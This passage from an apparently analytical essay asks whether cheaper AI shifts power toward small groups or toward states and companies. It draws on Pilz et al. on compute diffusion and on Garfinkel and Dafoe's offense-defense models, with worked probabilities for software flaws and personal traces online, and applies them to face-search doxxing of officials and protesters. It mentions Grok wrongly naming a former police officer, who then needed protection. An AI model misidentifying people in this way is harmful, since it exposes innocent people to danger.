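Each of these arguments assumes that small groups gain on the state. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper AI may not close the gap. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This gives more people access to a given ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the same improvements let everyone get more from a fixed budget, which they call the performance effect, so the biggest spenders move ahead too.

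Suppose the cost of training a model to any given standard halves every year. A large developer spends $100 million on a model with some new ability, and a small company can spend $1 million. The small company can train an equal model after about six and a half years, when the cost has fallen a hundredfold. By then, the large developer's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. Small groups eventually get every ability the leaders have, but by then the leaders have newer ones.

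Pilz and colleagues infer that dangerous abilities will usually appear first in the leaders' models, which gives society some time to prepare. Leaders could use their better models to find software flaws before criminals exploit them. But the lead matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. Face recognition on good portraits is also close to its ceiling, so a better algorithm would add little to a government's advantage, which comes from its collection of photographs and its power to detain people.

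The basic model also assumes that people use only AI models they have trained themselves, but the paper later relaxes this assumption. If a developer sells access to its model, releases the weights, or has them stolen, a small group can use the model without waiting until it can train its own. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, was not far behind Anthropic's best models at identifying where photographs were taken to within a kilometre, and the lead of Anthropic's models is too small to protect someone from a stalker trying to find them.

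The leading AI developers are companies, not governments. They can sell to governments, refuse to, or cut off existing customers. The American military used an outside company's software to pick targets in Iran. Relying on a private supplier that has the technology first makes a state less independent, though the state can also pass laws governing the supplier, subpoena it and tax it. Pilz and colleagues show that the centre can stay ahead, but whether a state or a company controls it is a separate question.

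### Rulers who need fewer people

A more pessimistic argument is that AI could let rulers act without human help. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had fired on demonstrators one day mutinied the next, and the Tsar abdicated within the week. If machines do the watching, arresting and fighting, nobody in the chain of command can refuse. If AI also does most of the work in the economy, a government can get its revenue from the companies that own it, as some states do from oil, and has less reason to keep ordinary taxpayers content.

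If the second explanation of Orwell's history is right, and rulers shared power because they needed riflemen, then drones and automated police remove one reason to share it. Cheap tools would do little to make up for citizens' loss of the power to withhold their labour. Bullock and colleagues see a related risk in automating officials' discretion. Software that replaces an immigration clerk applies whatever rule it has, even to a case the clerk might have judged too weak to pursue.

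Automated forces need fewer people, but they still need some to supply chips, repair drones and write software updates. Each of these workers can disrupt the force more by refusing to work than one soldier in a regiment could. Courts and elections also restrain governments. But courts rely on officials to obey their orders, so they may restrain a government less when a few loyal engineers can do the officials' work.

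In these cases, the government still relied heavily on people, who made the arrests that followed from Canary Mission's list and planned and flew the strikes on Iran. This reliance also led to a leak. A DHS employee angered by a killing gave activists a staff roster, which a machine would not have done. But hackers later took a much larger set of names from the department's data, so a government that replaced its staff with software could still have its secrets stolen.

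### Ten flaws

The arguments of Hammond, Buterin, and Pilz and colleagues all depend in some way on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defense depends on how much both sides invest, so it is not a fixed property of a technology. Increases in investment by both sides tend to help the attacker when investments are small and the defender when they are large.

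Take a program with ten flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker and a defender both search it. If the defender finds a flaw, the defender fixes it, and the attacker can no longer use it. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate how many usable flaws the attacker can expect to hold, with N for the number of flaws, A for the attacker's effort, D for the defender's effort, and one unit of effort finding one flaw on average:

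expected usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of usable flaws the attacker can expect is therefore the number it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If each side finds one of the ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, it can expect 2.5, and if each finds nine, it can expect 0.9 again.

An intruder often needs only one way in, so the chance of holding at least one usable flaw matters more than the average. Suppose that each side finds each flaw independently with probability p. The attacker can use a given flaw if the attacker finds it and the defender does not, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten flaws is:

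1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

If an attacker and a defender both search software for flaws badly, the attacker finds little. If both search very well, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. The attacker does best in between, when each side finds many flaws but not the same ones. Better AI tools can therefore make software less safe for some years and much safer later.

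The same pattern appears in land warfare. Suppose a border has ten places to attack, and each defending unit can stop two attacking units. The defender must spread its forces evenly, while the attacker can concentrate. If at most one unit from each side fits in each place and each side has two units, 1.2 attacking units break through. If each side has five, none do, because the defender can then stop a full unit at every place.

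Garfinkel and Dafoe note that attackers' and defenders' tools might also find the same flaws more often than people do. That would help the defender, who can fix any flaw that both sides find. But they assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that a defender who finds a flaw fixes it everywhere. In practice, users install updates late or never. If both sides find 99 percent of the flaws and users fix only 80 percent of those that defenders find, the attacker's chance of finding a way in rises from 9 to 90 percent. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the autumn's attacks, which suggests that known but unfixed flaws currently matter more than undiscovered ones.

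Attackers and defenders also seldom have equally good tools. An attacker who finds half of all flaws has a 5 percent chance of success against a bank that finds 99 percent of its own, and a 99.9 percent chance against a clinic that finds 1 percent. Small organisations can rely on their software suppliers to search for flaws, but they still have to install the fixes. Rapid improvement in these tools may therefore make large institutions safer while small ones remain easy targets.

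Some contests never turn in the defender's favour. For missiles fired at a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula in which Q is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it, P is the chance that one interceptor destroys it, and A and D are now the numbers of missiles and interceptors:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If each missile meets one interceptor and has a 10 percent chance of hitting its target, ten missiles produce one hit on average and a hundred produce ten. Raising both sides' numbers only adds damage, because interceptors would get in each other's way before the defender had enough to fill the sky. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might eventually saturate the air around a target, since they can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain. A rural police station would need its own defensive drones at all hours,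 because its attackers could choose when to strike.

### Why people are harder to protect than software

In the model, defenders eventually win only if three conditions hold. Fully covering a weak point must make it nearly useless to the attacker, defenders must be able to cover every weak point with enough investment, and protecting every point must protect the whole system. Software roughly meets these conditions, because a flaw disappears once somebody fixes it.

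A person can find the photographs, old posts, address records and other traces that make them vulnerable, but finding these traces does not remove them. Someone who searches for their own face on PimEyes learns where their picture appears and may persuade a few websites to take it down, but they cannot change their face. Archives already hold copies of old Reddit comments, data brokers go on selling public records, and friends keep posting new pictures. A person also cannot take back information that a stranger has already read.

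The ten-flaw calculation gives a different result for people than for software. Suppose a person has left ten traces online, any one of which would lead a stranger to them, and can remove only one in ten however good their tools are. If a searcher has a 1 percent chance of finding each trace, the searcher has about a 9 percent chance of success, much as with software. If the chance of finding each trace is 50 percent, the chance of success is 99.7 percent. At 99 percent, where software would be safe again, success is effectively certain, so better search never starts to favour the person.

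The calculation exaggerates by treating every trace as sufficient, and it ignores wrong names, which make a search less useful. Some people can also leave fewer traces. But false names are a weak protection for the public as a whole, because they move the harm to somebody else. Unlike technology, law can penalise whoever carries out certain searches or publications. It works best against companies with offices and customers within reach, as Clearview had in Illinois, and poorly against PimEyes.

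Organisations can recover from a leak more easily than their staff can. A government agency can change its passwords and rebuild its network, but its officers cannot change their faces, and more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors are now easier to find. The department still carries out deportations. A volunteer network can therefore gain a great deal of power over individual officials but very little over the state that employs them.

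### Two separate balances

A reader's *reply to vitalik on d acc* (2025) separates Buterin's proposal into two axes, offence against defence and big groups against small ones. People who ask whether AI favours the weak often treat the two as one. Small groups and large organisations can each attack or defend, so a tool can shift either balance without shifting the other.

The tool in the earlier example cut the work of naming someone from 100 hours to one for both the volunteers and the police, so neither gained an advantage over the other. But together they could now name 101,000 people a month instead of 1,010. Comparing the volunteers with the police would not show that everyone they might name had become a hundred times easier to expose.

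| Who attacks | Who is the target | What the target can do |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist with a hacking agent | Hospital | Fix flaws and restore files, but not recall leaked records |
| Volunteers with face search | Immigration agent | Delete online profiles, but not change their face |
| Immigration officers with face search | Protester | Go to court, usually with an advocacy group's help |
| Online crowd | Wrongly named stranger | Post a denial, or sue if the author can be found |

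Private individuals lose when the state and vigilantes both gain power, because both can target them and they have few tools of their own. They tend to need the state to protect them from vigilantes, or private groups to protect them from the state. A former police officer whom Grok wrongly named needed the police to move her to safety, and ICE's anonymous critics rely on the ACLU to resist prosecutors. Strong police and strong private groups can therefore each protect people, but only those they are willing to help.

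A small group can check the state without identifying ordinary people if its tool reaches only officials. Crespo's recording exposed one detective at work. A general face search, however, works on passers-by as well as on police. Christopher Howell's system in Portland covered only police officers, so even a wrong match would have identified another officer.
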